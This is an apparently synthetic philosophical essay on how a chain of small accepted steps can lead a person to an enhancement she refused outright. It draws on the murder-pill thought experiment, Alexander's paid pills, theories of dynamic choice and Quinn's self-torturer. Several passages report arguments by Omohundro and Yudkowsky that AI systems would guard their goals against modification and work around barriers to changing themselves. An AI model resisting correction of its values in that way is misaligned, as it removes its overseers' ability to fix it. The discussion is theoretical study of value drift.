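# Chains of small consents that lead to an enhancement a person refuses outright

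## The puzzle and the terms it needs

Human enhancement is the use of biomedical means to improve a person's body or mind beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives roughly that definition and adds that the same procedure can be either treatment or enhancement. Ankle surgery, for example, is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive advantage. Much of the debate concerns how far enhancement should go. A narrower problem arises for people who have already decided not to go very far. They might refuse a very large enhancement outright and still accept a long series of small ones that ends in the same place.

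Suppose a clinic offers a woman named Ana a procedure that would make her mind ten times as capable. She refuses because she thinks that with such a mind she would stop caring about the people and books she loves, though she has no objection to being cleverer. The clinic then offers her a smaller change that would make her 10% more capable but take away a tenth of her attachment to those people and books. She accepts, and she keeps accepting when the clinic repeats the offer, for 25 steps in all. Each step multiplies her ability by 1.1 and her remaining attachment by 0.9, so after *n* steps her ability is 1.1ⁿ times its original level and her attachment 0.9ⁿ times.

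| Steps taken | Ability (start = 1) | Attachment left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 35% |
| 15 | 4.2 | 21% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 12% |
| 25 | 10.8 | 7% |

This is a toy model with invented numbers. Nobody has a scale for saying that one mind is ten times another or for measuring love in percentages. Attachment also need not fall as ability rises. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, points out that a music lover with a vastly better mind might leave Bach for something more complex but would probably still love music, and a couple who share that love might well keep it. The model assumes that Ana's fear is correct because, if it were mistaken, someone could tell her so and there would be little left to discuss.

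Measured against where Ana started, the losses come early and most of the gains come late. The first step takes away ten points of her original attachment and adds a tenth of her original ability. The last step takes away less than one point and adds nearly as much ability as she had at the start. By the seventh step she has lost more than half of her attachment and has not yet doubled her ability. Yet every offer looks the same to her when she receives it, because each one adds a tenth to her current ability and takes away a tenth of her current attachment.

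A *chain* is a series of offers, each of which the person accepts in their condition at the time. The *endpoint* is the condition they are in after the last accepted step. The *first self* is Ana when she refuses the endpoint, before she has taken any step, and a *later self* is Ana after one or more steps, with whatever values she has by then. These are stages of one person, and nothing here depends on Ana becoming someone else. *Value drift* is a gradual, unintended change in what a person cares about. Ana's fading attachment is an example, since she accepts it as a downside and never seeks it.

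### Moderate and radical enhancement

The enhancement Ana refuses is radical in the philosopher Nicholas Agar's sense. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes Agar's definitions. An enhancement is moderate if it raises an important ability or trait to a level "within or close to" what humans can now reach, and radical if the new level would "greatly exceed" what is currently possible. Agar accepts moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. His markers for the human limit are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genetic modification that gave someone the ability of a current elite athlete could be moderate. A review of Agar's 2014 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some of his radical cases, including running a marathon in fifteen minutes and living for a thousand years.

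Agar admits that there is a grey area between the two. Blackford gives the example of a drug that lets someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds. People could argue about which kind of enhancement that is, but not about a person who runs like a cheetah. The vagueness does no harm for most purposes, because Agar argues against the clear examples, but it matters a good deal for a chain of small consents, which passes through the grey area on its way to a clear example.

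Both definitions concern the level a person reaches, not the size of the step that takes them there. Suppose Ana starts with ordinary ability and increases it by 10% at a time. Her first step leaves her comfortably within the human range, while her twenty-first, which feels no bigger to her, takes her to 7.4 times where she began. Whether that late step is moderate depends on whose limits count as "currently possible". It is radical compared with unenhanced people, but moderate compared with a population that has already taken twenty such steps. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) bases its proposal on the second comparison. A society repeatedly enhances itself moderately, each new range becomes the norm, and after many generations the result is radical from the viewpoint of the unenhanced. Ana does all of this within one life, and her refusal was about a level rather than a rate. The sensible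 yardstick for her is therefore the human range at the time she refused. By that yardstick, her chain begins with moderate enhancements and ends with a radical one, and no single step obviously marks the change.

### What a person would want if they knew more

One way to try to settle the matter is to ask what Ana *really* wants. The most developed version of that question in the literature on AI is extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the person they wished to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* names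 three directions for extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some self-control. The further the extrapolation goes, the less the result resembles the original person, and Yudkowsky grades this by distance. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained; at medium distance, he would need long education and argument first; at long distance, his present self would find the answer incomprehensible. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating the volition of humanity as a whole, as a goal for a superintelligent AI, but the one-person version is enough for Ana. In her case, though, "thinks faster" is ambiguous. An Ana who thinks faster might be the first self with more time to reflect, or she might be the endpoint, a mind ten times as capable that no longer cares about the books. Arbital's solution is to tie the extrapolation to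 the mind the person has now, so that a murder pill, an imagined pill that makes a peaceful person willing to kill, would not make killing right for whoever took it.

### When the case is a real puzzle

People often refuse something and later come round to it, and mostly nobody finds this strange. Ana's case is strange only under certain conditions.

Ana's refusal has to be informed, in the sense that she knows what would happen to her ability and her attachments, and no fact anyone could tell her would change her answer. If she refused because she wrongly believed that enhanced people die young, she would be in the same position as Fred with the wrong box. But she can't be required to know what it is like to have the enhanced mind. L. A. Paul, whose work on transformative experience Blackford discusses, holds that some experiences teach a person things that no one can learn in any other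 way, and also change the standards by which the person judges them. Becoming a parent may be one such experience. People considering parenthood can at least watch other parents, but Blackford worries that nobody has yet been through radical enhancement.

The refusal also has to concern the endpoint. If Ana were only afraid of one dangerous operation, 25 safe ones would meet her objection, and her change of answer would need no explanation. Her actual grounds are deep commitments of the kind Agar (2014) mentions in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, such as love for a spouse or a lifelong passion for Jane Austen's fiction. When Danaher asked why the transition could not be gradual, Agar replied that sudden changes are more frightening than slow ones, but that dementia is worth preventing even when it comes on slowly. The comparison shows that an objection to a condition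 can still hold however slowly the condition arrives, though it does not prove that Ana's endpoint is anything like dementia.

Ana does not need a theory of human nature to object in this way. Davies gives the example of a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is not inhuman, and she may be quite content with it when she is older, but she still has some reason to resist it now. For Davies, what counts is how much a value matters to the person who holds it, so Ana can appeal to how much her books matter to her.

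Nobody forces a step on her, either. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, takes a distinction between *opting*, *converting* and *drifting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when they confront a life-changing transition as something to take up as their own, converts, in Ji's sense, when coercion moves them into a new set of values, and drifts when they enter a future through inertia, circumstance or the momentum of a procedure. Ana has not been converted, because nobody forced her, but she may have drifted. She faced the large question once, when she turned the clinic down, and she can then say yes 25 times without facing it again. Her later contentment would not show that she hadn't drifted, since, as Ji notes, the distinction is about how someone enters a future, and a life that a person drifted into may still be satisfying.

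Finally, no one lies to her. Each offer comes with a true account of what it will do. A clinic that describes every step accurately but never mentions that it plans to offer 24 more has told no lie, though Ana might reasonably feel cheated if she found out. The puzzle arises whether the clinic keeps quiet about the later steps or shows her the complete list from the beginning.

Ana has 26 possible conditions, numbered from 0 to 25. At the start she prefers condition 0 to condition 25. After *k* steps, for every *k* from 0 to 24, she prefers condition *k* + 1 to condition *k*. If she held all these preferences at once, they would be circular, and one might reasonably ask her to reconsider. But she holds them at different times and with different degrees of attachment, so she need not be inconsistent at any one time. It is therefore hard to identify the step at which she went wrong, or to be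 sure that she went wrong at all.

### How this differs from a slippery slope argument

All of this can sound like a slippery slope argument, which is a different thing. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, gives such arguments four parts:

1. An action *x* is, on the face of it, morally permissible.
2. If we do *x*, a series of small and similar steps will probably lead to *y*.
3. *y* is immoral.
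4. So *x* is probably immoral.

The second line is a prediction, and LaFollette's main complaint is that people who use these arguments seldom support it. In one of his examples, a counsellor tells an alcoholic, two years sober, not to have even one drink at an office party. In another, someone tells two devoted parents not to go out to dinner without their children, because they will end up mortgaging the children's education to pay for a cruise. The arguments have the same form, but the counsellor's is good because she knows what happened the last few times her client had just one drink. The other is absurd because nothing similar is known about the parents. LaFollette concludes that the slope adds nothing to an argument that has such evidence, and only plays on people's fears in one that doesn't.

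Ana's case stipulates, rather than predicts, that she accepts every step, and the question is what to make of the result. The third line differs too, because someone who offers a slippery slope argument assumes that *y* is bad, whereas Ana's first and last selves would disagree about whether the endpoint is bad. LaFollette's history gives us reason not to simply side with the first self. Opponents of abolition and women's rights used slippery slope arguments, and they were right that small changes would lead to larger ones but wrong that the larger ones were bad. Many people could see that they were wrong only after the small changes had shifted their views. Also, in many slippery slope arguments, different people take different steps. Those who oppose assisted suicide on these grounds fear what later doctors will do after earlier doctors have made exceptions. In a chain, one person takes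 all the steps, which is why that person's consent might count for something.

LaFollette also distinguishes the consistency argument, which holds that the reason for doing *x* is already a reason for doing *y*. Someone could argue that if a tenth more ability is worth a tenth of Ana's attachment once, it is worth it 25 times, so she should accept the endpoint now. Ana can reasonably reply that a person can be willing to give up some of what they love for a gain without being willing to give up nearly all of it for a larger one.

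Anyone who uses the case to advise Ana to refuse the first step because she will not stop there, however, is using slope reasoning. The prediction that she will not stop is a claim about how people behave, and it needs the kind of evidence the counsellor had.

### Three questions

A chain might work in either of two ways. Ana's values might change along the way, leaving her less attached to her original ones at each new offer. Or her values might stay the same while each step seems too small to be worth refusing. A safeguard against one of these mechanisms may not work against the other.

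Another question is whether the result is legitimate. Ana agreed to every step but refused the enhancement they led to. Paul describes the general difficulty as a choice between the preferences a person has before an experience and those they have after it. Blackford finds it plausible that people can only act on their current values, but adds that those values usually include some openness to change, which makes a person's initial refusal less final than it looks.

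We also need to ask what an AI should do, since it might make the offers, predict which ones Ana will take, or have the job of guarding her refusal. A system that aims to satisfy the preferences people express would count her chain as 25 successes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that such a standard cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. Ji similarly worries that AI can keep up the outward signs of choice while people drift. One apparent remedy is extrapolated volition. In its collective form, described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligence would act on what most people would want under idealized conditions, to the extent that they agree. Recent writers on alignment are cautious about it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing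 extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations, objects that the method still makes what people would want the test of correctness, and so requires solving the whole problem of extrapolating it. In Ana's case, an AI that extrapolates from her first self may get the opposite answer from one that extrapolates from her last, so someone has to decide which self to start from.

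## Steps that change the values used to judge the next step

Each step reduces Ana's love for her people and her books, which is also her reason for minding the loss. After ten steps she has 35% of that love left, so she has much less reason to refuse the clinic's eleventh offer than she had when she first refused. The murder pill is a simpler example of the same problem, though writers on AI first used it to argue for nearly the opposite point, that a mind which understands what it is doing will keep its values.

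### Why Gandhi refuses the murder pill

Yudkowsky (2006) gave one of the first statements of the murder pill thought experiment in a chapter on AI risk drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He often met people who thought a reliably friendly AI was impossible to build, because a powerful enough system could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replied that the ability to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people stay alive.

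Later versions offer the pill to Gandhi, the Indian independence leader who preached non-violence. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* spells out his reasoning. Gandhi expects that the pill would make him want to murder people, that he would then do it, and that more people would die. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. He doesn't need a separate desire to stay as he is, because concern for the victims and a correct prediction are enough. By the same reasoning, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips would refuse to stop caring about them, since the world would then contain fewer paperclips.

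Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued for this conclusion about machines in general. He predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has good reason to guard its goals beforehand. He allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as an agent in a conflict that might give itself a taste for costly revenge and tell its enemies, to deter them.

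The argument requires Gandhi to foresee what the pill will make him do and to judge those results by the values he has now. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) write only that he will "likely" refuse, and they expect an AI's goals to be stable provided that it can correctly project the results of changing itself. If Gandhi judged the results by the values he would have afterwards, he might take the pill happily, because the later Gandhi would not object to the murders.

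Even then, he might agree if offered enough in return. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, presumably because a system with no money can do little for its goals anyway. In the LessWrong post *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), erratio asked whether anything anyone could say would convince Gandhi to take the pill, and separately whether it would be ethical to force it on him if a serial killer were hiding under his bed and the pill would give him a chance to save his own life. The same post describes Charlie, a depressed man who refuses a cure because he would regard his later cheerfulness as a delusion. One commenter answered that it depends on what else Charlie values. If he cares about his family and his depression is hurting them,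 he might take the cure for their sake.

### Alexander's paid pills

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took up the example in 2012 in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* and added a payment and a smaller dose. His Gandhi turns down $1 million to take the full pill. Then someone offers him the same amount to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by only 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he still wouldn't kill anybody, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

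The original Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, to take five pills and stop. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to a Gandhi with 95% of the original reluctance to kill, who cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander asks what would happen if each Gandhi were comfortable with a successor at most 5% more murderous than himself. The original would be willing to go down to 95%, the 95% Gandhi to 90%, and so on until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

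A commenter on the essay, scmbradley, pointed out that each pill must remove one percentage point of Gandhi's original reluctance, not 1% of whatever remains. A hundred such pills leave him with no reluctance, while a hundred that each removed 1% of the remainder would leave him with 37% of the original. Each of Ana's steps removes a tenth of her remaining attachment, so it never quite reaches zero.

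Alexander argues that slippery slopes are real wherever a policy also affects people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. LaFollette complains that people who use slippery slope arguments seldom support their predictions. Alexander's account helps by giving them a mechanism to look for, but someone still has to show that it is at work in each case.

The passage of time can change a person's preferences as the pill does. Alexander plays the computer game *Civilization* and means to go to bed at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem well worth ten minutes of lost sleep. He reasons the same way at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains such reversals by the way people discount the future. From a distance, they prefer a large later reward to a small early one, but the small one gains value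 faster as it approaches, and for a while they prefer it. The encyclopedia's example is a person who always plans to save for retirement but always spends the money on one more indulgence first. That person will soon regret the spending, and Alexander will regret staying up when he is at work the next morning. But a Gandhi who has taken every pill regrets nothing, which makes his case harder to call a failure of self-control.

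### Naive, foresighted and resolute choice

Economists studied plans that fail in this way long before anyone thought of the murder pill. In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz described a person who plans how to spread their spending over time but no longer likes the plan when the time comes to follow it. Someone who doesn't notice this tendency will keep making plans and dropping them, while someone who does can either bind themselves to a plan in advance or choose the best plan they will actually carry out.

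The best-known example of the problem is Peter Hammond's potential addict, from 1976. A man is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to enjoy it for a while and then give it up, his second choice is never to start, and he least wants to become an addict. Once he has started, he will prefer to go on. If he is *naive*, he starts with the intention of giving up and becomes an addict. If he is *foresighted* (the literature calls this "sophisticated"), he predicts that he would not give up, so he never starts. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for a third possibility, *resolute* choice. A resolute man starts, and later gives up because that was his plan, even though by then he would otherwise prefer to continue.

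Sometimes it makes no difference whether a person chooses naively or with foresight. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which both kinds of consumer arrive at the same plan and never revise it, as if their tastes had not changed. For Gandhi the difference is enormous, as a calculation shows. Alexander does not work the example through, and the calculation needs slightly tidier rules than his. Suppose someone will offer Gandhi exactly 100 pills, one at a time, at $1 million each, and he can stop whenever he likes but can never go back. At every point he wants as much money as possible, but he would rather stop at once than end up more than five pills beyond where he is.

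A naive Gandhi plans to take five pills. After the first, he plans again with his changed values and wants five more, which would make six in all. He never intends to take more than five further pills, yet he ends up taking all 100. He correctly predicts what each pill will do to him and is wrong only about what he will do when the next offer comes.

A foresighted Gandhi knows how many pills there are and reasons backward from the last.

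1. If he had already taken 95, he would go on to 100, since that is only five pills further. The same is true from 96, 97, 98 and 99.
2. If he had taken 94, one more pill would bring him to 95, and from there he would go on to 100. That is six pills away, which is too far, so at 94 he would stop.
3. From anywhere between 89 and 93 he could safely go on, because he would stop at 94. From 88 he would also end at 94, but that is again six pills away, so at 88 he would stop.
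4. The pattern repeats every six pills, through 82, 76 and so on down to 10 and 4.

At the start, then, he can see that taking the first pill will lead him to take four in total. Four is within his tolerance, so he takes them, collects $4 million and stops. He needs no oath to stop there, because he knows that a fifth pill would lead to a tenth.

A resolute Gandhi takes five, the number he likes best at the start, and keeps to it. The results for slightly different numbers of pills are as follows. (Pills beyond the hundredth would have to make him positively keen on murder, but that does not affect the sum.)

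| Pills on offer | Naive Gandhi takes | Foresighted Gandhi takes | Resolute Gandhi takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 101 | 101 | 5 | 5 |
| 102 | 102 | 0 | 5 |
| 103 | 103 | 1 | 5 |

The foresighted Gandhi always takes as many pills as the remainder when the number offered is divided by six. With 102 pills, his stopping points are 96, 90 and so on down to 0, so he refuses even the first pill. Alexander thinks it would be odd to refuse what is basically a free million dollars for a barely noticeable change, but this Gandhi does so because of two extra pills at the end of the chain that he was never going to take.

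His foresight therefore depends on knowing how many offers will come. Suppose he has stopped at four of 100 pills, and the seller then announces one more. With 101 pills, all the stopping points move up by one, so he can safely take a fifth. When the seller announces another, he can safely take a sixth. If the seller keeps doing this and Gandhi believes him every time, the seller can lead him as far as a naive Gandhi would go. After a few rounds Gandhi would presumably stop believing the seller, but then he would no longer know which pill is the last, so he couldn't reason backward from it. If the offers never run out, six patterns of stopping points are consistent, with starting points from 0 to 5. He would prefer the pattern that starts at 5, but he can't single it out by reasoning backward.

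Resolute choice has none of these problems, and it often pays better. With 100 pills the resolute Gandhi gets $1 million more than the foresighted one, and with 102 he gets $5 million more. His 95% self is also pleased with the result, since it prefers stopping at five to stopping at four or taking none. McClennen defended resolute choice on roughly these grounds, arguing that people who can stick to their plans do better than people who have to plan on the assumption that they won't. But once Gandhi has taken five pills, he is comparing five with ten rather than with four, and his resolution has to be enough to stop him.

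### How a fence works

Alexander doubts that resolution is always enough, and proposes fixing a stopping point and defending it. He calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied the points people settle on without discussion because they stand out. Schelling was also interested in why people struggle to do what they have decided to do. Schelling (1980) mentions the Christmas savings schemes that banks offer to customers who are bad at saving. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

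The 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence from five pills to ten. Five more pills would bring in another $5 million, and he finds the further change in his values acceptable. He remembers why he stopped at five, but he no longer shares the worry. If he has given his friend hostages, they therefore have to be worth more to him than the extra money, and the friend, whether a person or an AI, has to refuse when he asks for them back.

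A fence can sometimes hold without hostages. When Alexander compares stopping at midnight with stopping at 12:10, he always prefers 12:10. But he can tell himself that once he has ignored midnight he will probably play all night, and that thought is frightening enough to make him turn off the computer. Gandhi could think in the same way. If he believes that after breaking his first fence he will break the next one too, he will expect to take the other 94 pills after the sixth, and even the 95% Gandhi does not want that. This works only as long as he believes it. An obvious stopping point helps, because if he can persuade himself that ten pills was just as natural a place to stop as five, he will expect to stop at ten.

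Any fence also has to depend on something the steps don't change. The pill in erratio's post makes murder seem acceptable without changing any other value, so a Gandhi who had taken it would still care about his oath and his possessions. A pill that also made him careless about promises would weaken both his pacifism and his oath. It might even remove his reason for taking the pills. The original Gandhi wants the money to save lives, and it isn't obvious that a Gandhi who has taken 60 pills would still give it to charity.

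In Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", which came up in the comments on erratio's post, something like this happens in one large step. A committed pacifist wants to kill the robber who shot his partner, but his convictions stop him. He buys a temporary change of outlook that will make him feel that people are just meat. When he confronts the robber, he decides to let him live, because if nobody matters then his partner's death doesn't matter either. He shoots only when the robber rushes at him, and he feels no remorse. The change wears off by itself, but by the end of the story he intends to buy a permanent version. A story is not evidence of how people behave, but this one illustrates a weakness of time limits as a safeguard, which is that they end the change but not necessarily the wish for it.

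### What the slide requires

Gandhi takes every pill only if three conditions hold. First, the pills must weaken the value that was holding him back. If they changed his taste in music instead, he would judge the sixth pill as he judged the first. Second, he must measure his tolerance from where he is now. If every later Gandhi insisted on keeping 95% of the *original* reluctance, even a naive Gandhi would stop after five pills. Third, he must either be short-sighted, or look ahead but have no way to bind himself and be wrong about how many offers are coming.

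A person can slide too far without any change in values, as the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer does. Alexander also imagines a country with 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and a hostile atheist bloc with the other 49%. A Zoroastrian who doesn't object when the government bans the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains still has all her old values, but the religious share of the population is down to 48%, and she can no longer prevent a ban on her own religion. Gandhi, by contrast, can refuse at any point but stops wanting to.

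The assumption about tolerance is the most doubtful part of the murder-pill story. Alexander introduces it only as a supposition, and his reason for the original limit does not support it. The original Gandhi stops at 95% because that may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his pacifist ideals. But then the 95% Gandhi still pursues them and can see that a 90% Gandhi might not, so he seems to have the same reason to stop. For the slide to continue, the pill must also make him care less about what his successors might do. Perhaps it would, but people sometimes keep a standard after losing some of the feeling behind it, as when a man who is bored with his marriage is still sure that he ought not to leave.

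Ana's case fits the assumption better. She objects to losing her attachment because she is attached, so her objection would naturally fade as the attachment does. Suppose she will always accept any condition that keeps at least half of the attachment she has at that moment. (The half is invented, like the rest of her model.) Six steps would leave her with 53% and seven with 48%, so she tolerates six at a time. If she is naive, she takes all 25. If she is foresighted and knows there are 25, she finds stopping points at 18, 11 and 4, and stops after four steps, 46% more capable and with 66% of her attachment. If she is resolute, she takes six and ends up 77% more capable with 53% of it. If the clinic had planned 28 steps, the foresighted Ana would have refused the first.

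This makes the clinic's silence about the later steps more serious than it first appeared, because those steps are all she still needs to know to predict where she will stop. She could learn them from the complete list, as long as she could trust the clinic not to add to it. A fence depends less on the clinic, because she can limit herself to six steps without knowing how many there are.

Ana would need to choose carefully what to stake on her commitment. Her library would be a poor choice, because by the sixth step she would care about it only about half as much as she does now. A large sum of money would work better, or a promise, if the steps don't change her honesty. She should also expect her later self to be good at getting around whatever she sets up. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system treats barriers to changing itself as problems to solve, and after six steps Ana would be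 77% better at solving problems than she was when she made the commitment. Her extra ability might improve her foresight too, but she would use it to protect the attachments she has by then.

Getting round the fence might not be a mistake, because a fence at six steps would keep Ana from changing for the better as well as for the worse. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, but they add that most random changes of values would be even worse than no change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a series of choices as a problem when it badly serves concerns that the person has throughout, and sets aside people left with no lasting concerns by some great transformation. At six steps Ana still has roughly half of her old attachment, and she can sensibly worry that the chain is serving it badly. At 25 steps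 she has 7%, and it is hard to say whether she has failed to look after something she cares about or has mostly stopped caring about it.

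## Steps too small to seem worth refusing

Gandhi keeps taking pills because each one weakens his objection to the next. But a person can go just as far wrong without any change in what they care about. Quinn (1990) made this point in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* with a story about a man, a dial and a weekly payment.

### The self-torturer

The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes a man who wears an electrical device that he can never take off. Its settings are numbered from 0 to 1,000, and each passes slightly more current through his body than the one below. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can tell distant ones apart, and the highest are excruciating. Once a week he may compare all the settings, then either stay where he is or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting. If he moves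 up every week, he will reach the top in a little over 19 years, with $10 million and in constant agony.

Suppose he is at setting 400. Setting 401 feels the same and pays $10,000 more, so he has a good reason to move up and apparently none to stay. The same reasoning works at every other setting. Yet, as Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, once he reaches the top he would return all the money, and pay something extra, to go back to 0. He has always wanted more money and less pain, and has always thought that no sum could make up for a life of agony.

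Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes some of his examples. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but many bites do, and pleasant moments of idleness may add up to a wasted life.

Let *s*ₙ stand for stopping at setting *n* with the money earned by then, and let ≻ mean that he prefers one thing to another. His preferences are:

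*s*₁ ≻ *s*₀, *s*₂ ≻ *s*₁, …, *s*₁₀₀₀ ≻ *s*₉₉₉, but *s*₀ ≻ *s*₁₀₀₀.

His preferences go round in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a version with only three options, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, which represents preferences by giving each option a numerical value. If every setting had a value *V*, the 1,000 changes in value from one setting to the next would add up to *V*(1000) − *V*(0). That total would be negative, because he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so at least one of the changes would have to be negative. But every change would have to be positive, because he prefers each setting to the one below it.

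Circular preferences also seem to make a person easy to exploit. Someone who holds B will pay a little to swap it for A, a little more to swap A for C, and more again to get B back. The self-torturer can't return to a lower setting, but if he could, he might give up his fortune at the highest setting to return to 0, and then be ready to begin again.

Ana's preferences follow the same pattern as the self-torturer's, but hers are spread over time, while he holds all of his at once. He could list them all on the first day, and the list would still be correct on the last.

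### Whether every step is harmless

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), argued that some of the steps are bad bargains even though the man can't feel any single one. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of the argument, he first has a trial period in which he tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Some neighboring settings must differ like this, since he describes the two ends of the dial so differently. Once he has seen the record, he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and sooner or later avoiding the extra pain will matter more to him than another $10,000.

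Quinn wanted steps too small to detect even by comparison with other settings, which Tenenbaum and Raffman show is impossible. Suppose every two neighbouring settings felt alike and also compared alike with every other setting. Since 1 feels like 2, 0 would also feel like 2. By the same reasoning, 0 would feel like 3, and eventually like 1,000, which is agony.

They still reject the solution, because the man may care only about how he feels now, and a record of what he says on other occasions doesn't show that he feels any difference now. The solution also fails to cover some very similar cases. Suppose that every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, so that no cigarette is a worse choice than the one before. Under standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should smoke either every cigarette or none, yet smoking a few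 and then giving up seems perfectly sensible. Enhancement could work the same way. If each of 25 procedures had an independent 1% chance of causing permanent damage, a patient who had them all would face a 22% chance of it. She might accept the 1% risk each time a doctor offered it and still think it mad to accept a 22% risk.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends standard theory by comparing the case to the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who applies that rule often enough will have to call five grains a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the rule fails for some number of grains, though either nobody can know which number or the meaning of "heap" doesn't settle it. Elson thinks "the next turn of the dial is worth it" fails in the same way.

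Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison and rejected it. The man isn't looking for the last bearable level of pain, they argue, but asking each time whether a little more pain is worth the money. Elson replies that this comparison can have a blurred boundary as well, and gives an example in which each payment adds 5 units of value while the pain at setting *n* costs about 1.33ⁿ units. Rounded to whole units, the totals are:

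| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 11 | 55 | 23 | 32 |
| 15 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97 | −17 |
| 20 | 100 | 305 | −205 |

The best place to stop is setting 10. The eleventh turn leaves him worse off by less than one unit, which he could easily miss, but the sixteenth sets him back about 19 units and leaves him worse off than if he had never started. A real person would know only a rough range for the best setting, and Elson advises stopping somewhere inside it. Elson admits that nobody has fully explained the version in which the man truly can't feel the steps.

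That gap matters less for Ana. Each of her steps is small but takes something away from her, and she would presumably notice what she lost in the first one.

### Stopping although the next step looks better

Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dynamic choice, argues that the circular preferences can be reasonable, but that a rational person doesn't have to act on each of them in turn. People also sort outcomes into broad categories such as acceptable and terrible, and a person can stop while things are still acceptable even if they would prefer the next setting. This deals with the threat of exploitation, because a trader can only exploit someone who makes every swap they prefer. But the self-torturer still doesn't know where to stop, because no single turn seems to take him from acceptable to terrible.

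Quinn argued that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if he wants to go further when he gets there. This is the resolute choice that would stop Gandhi at five pills. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this answer gives the plan too much importance. Suppose he plans to stop at 25, but changes his mind and stops at 26. He has more money and feels no different, and if 26 is still an acceptable place to stop, it is hard to see what he did wrong.

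The philosopher Michael Bratman's explanation is that if the man abandons his plan at 25, he can expect to go all the way to the top and regret it. Alexander uses the same reasoning to make himself turn off his computer at midnight. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has no reason to expect this, because the top of the dial is plainly unacceptable and he can still stop before reaching it. They seem right about an ideally rational person, but Bratman's reasoning is still useful to anyone who knows they tend to carry on. The self-torturer is also better placed to keep a plan than Gandhi is, because at 25 he dreads the top of the dial as much as ever.

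Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with the *vague project*, something a person carries out over time with no exact point at which it succeeds or fails. Their main example is writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon the writer could always read one more newspaper article, since the book doesn't depend on those few minutes, but a writer who always reasoned like this would never finish. To be rational, the writer must therefore do enough work over the whole period, but doesn't have to work at any particular moment. The writer is *permitted* to work at any moment, even if reading would be more enjoyable and would do no harm.

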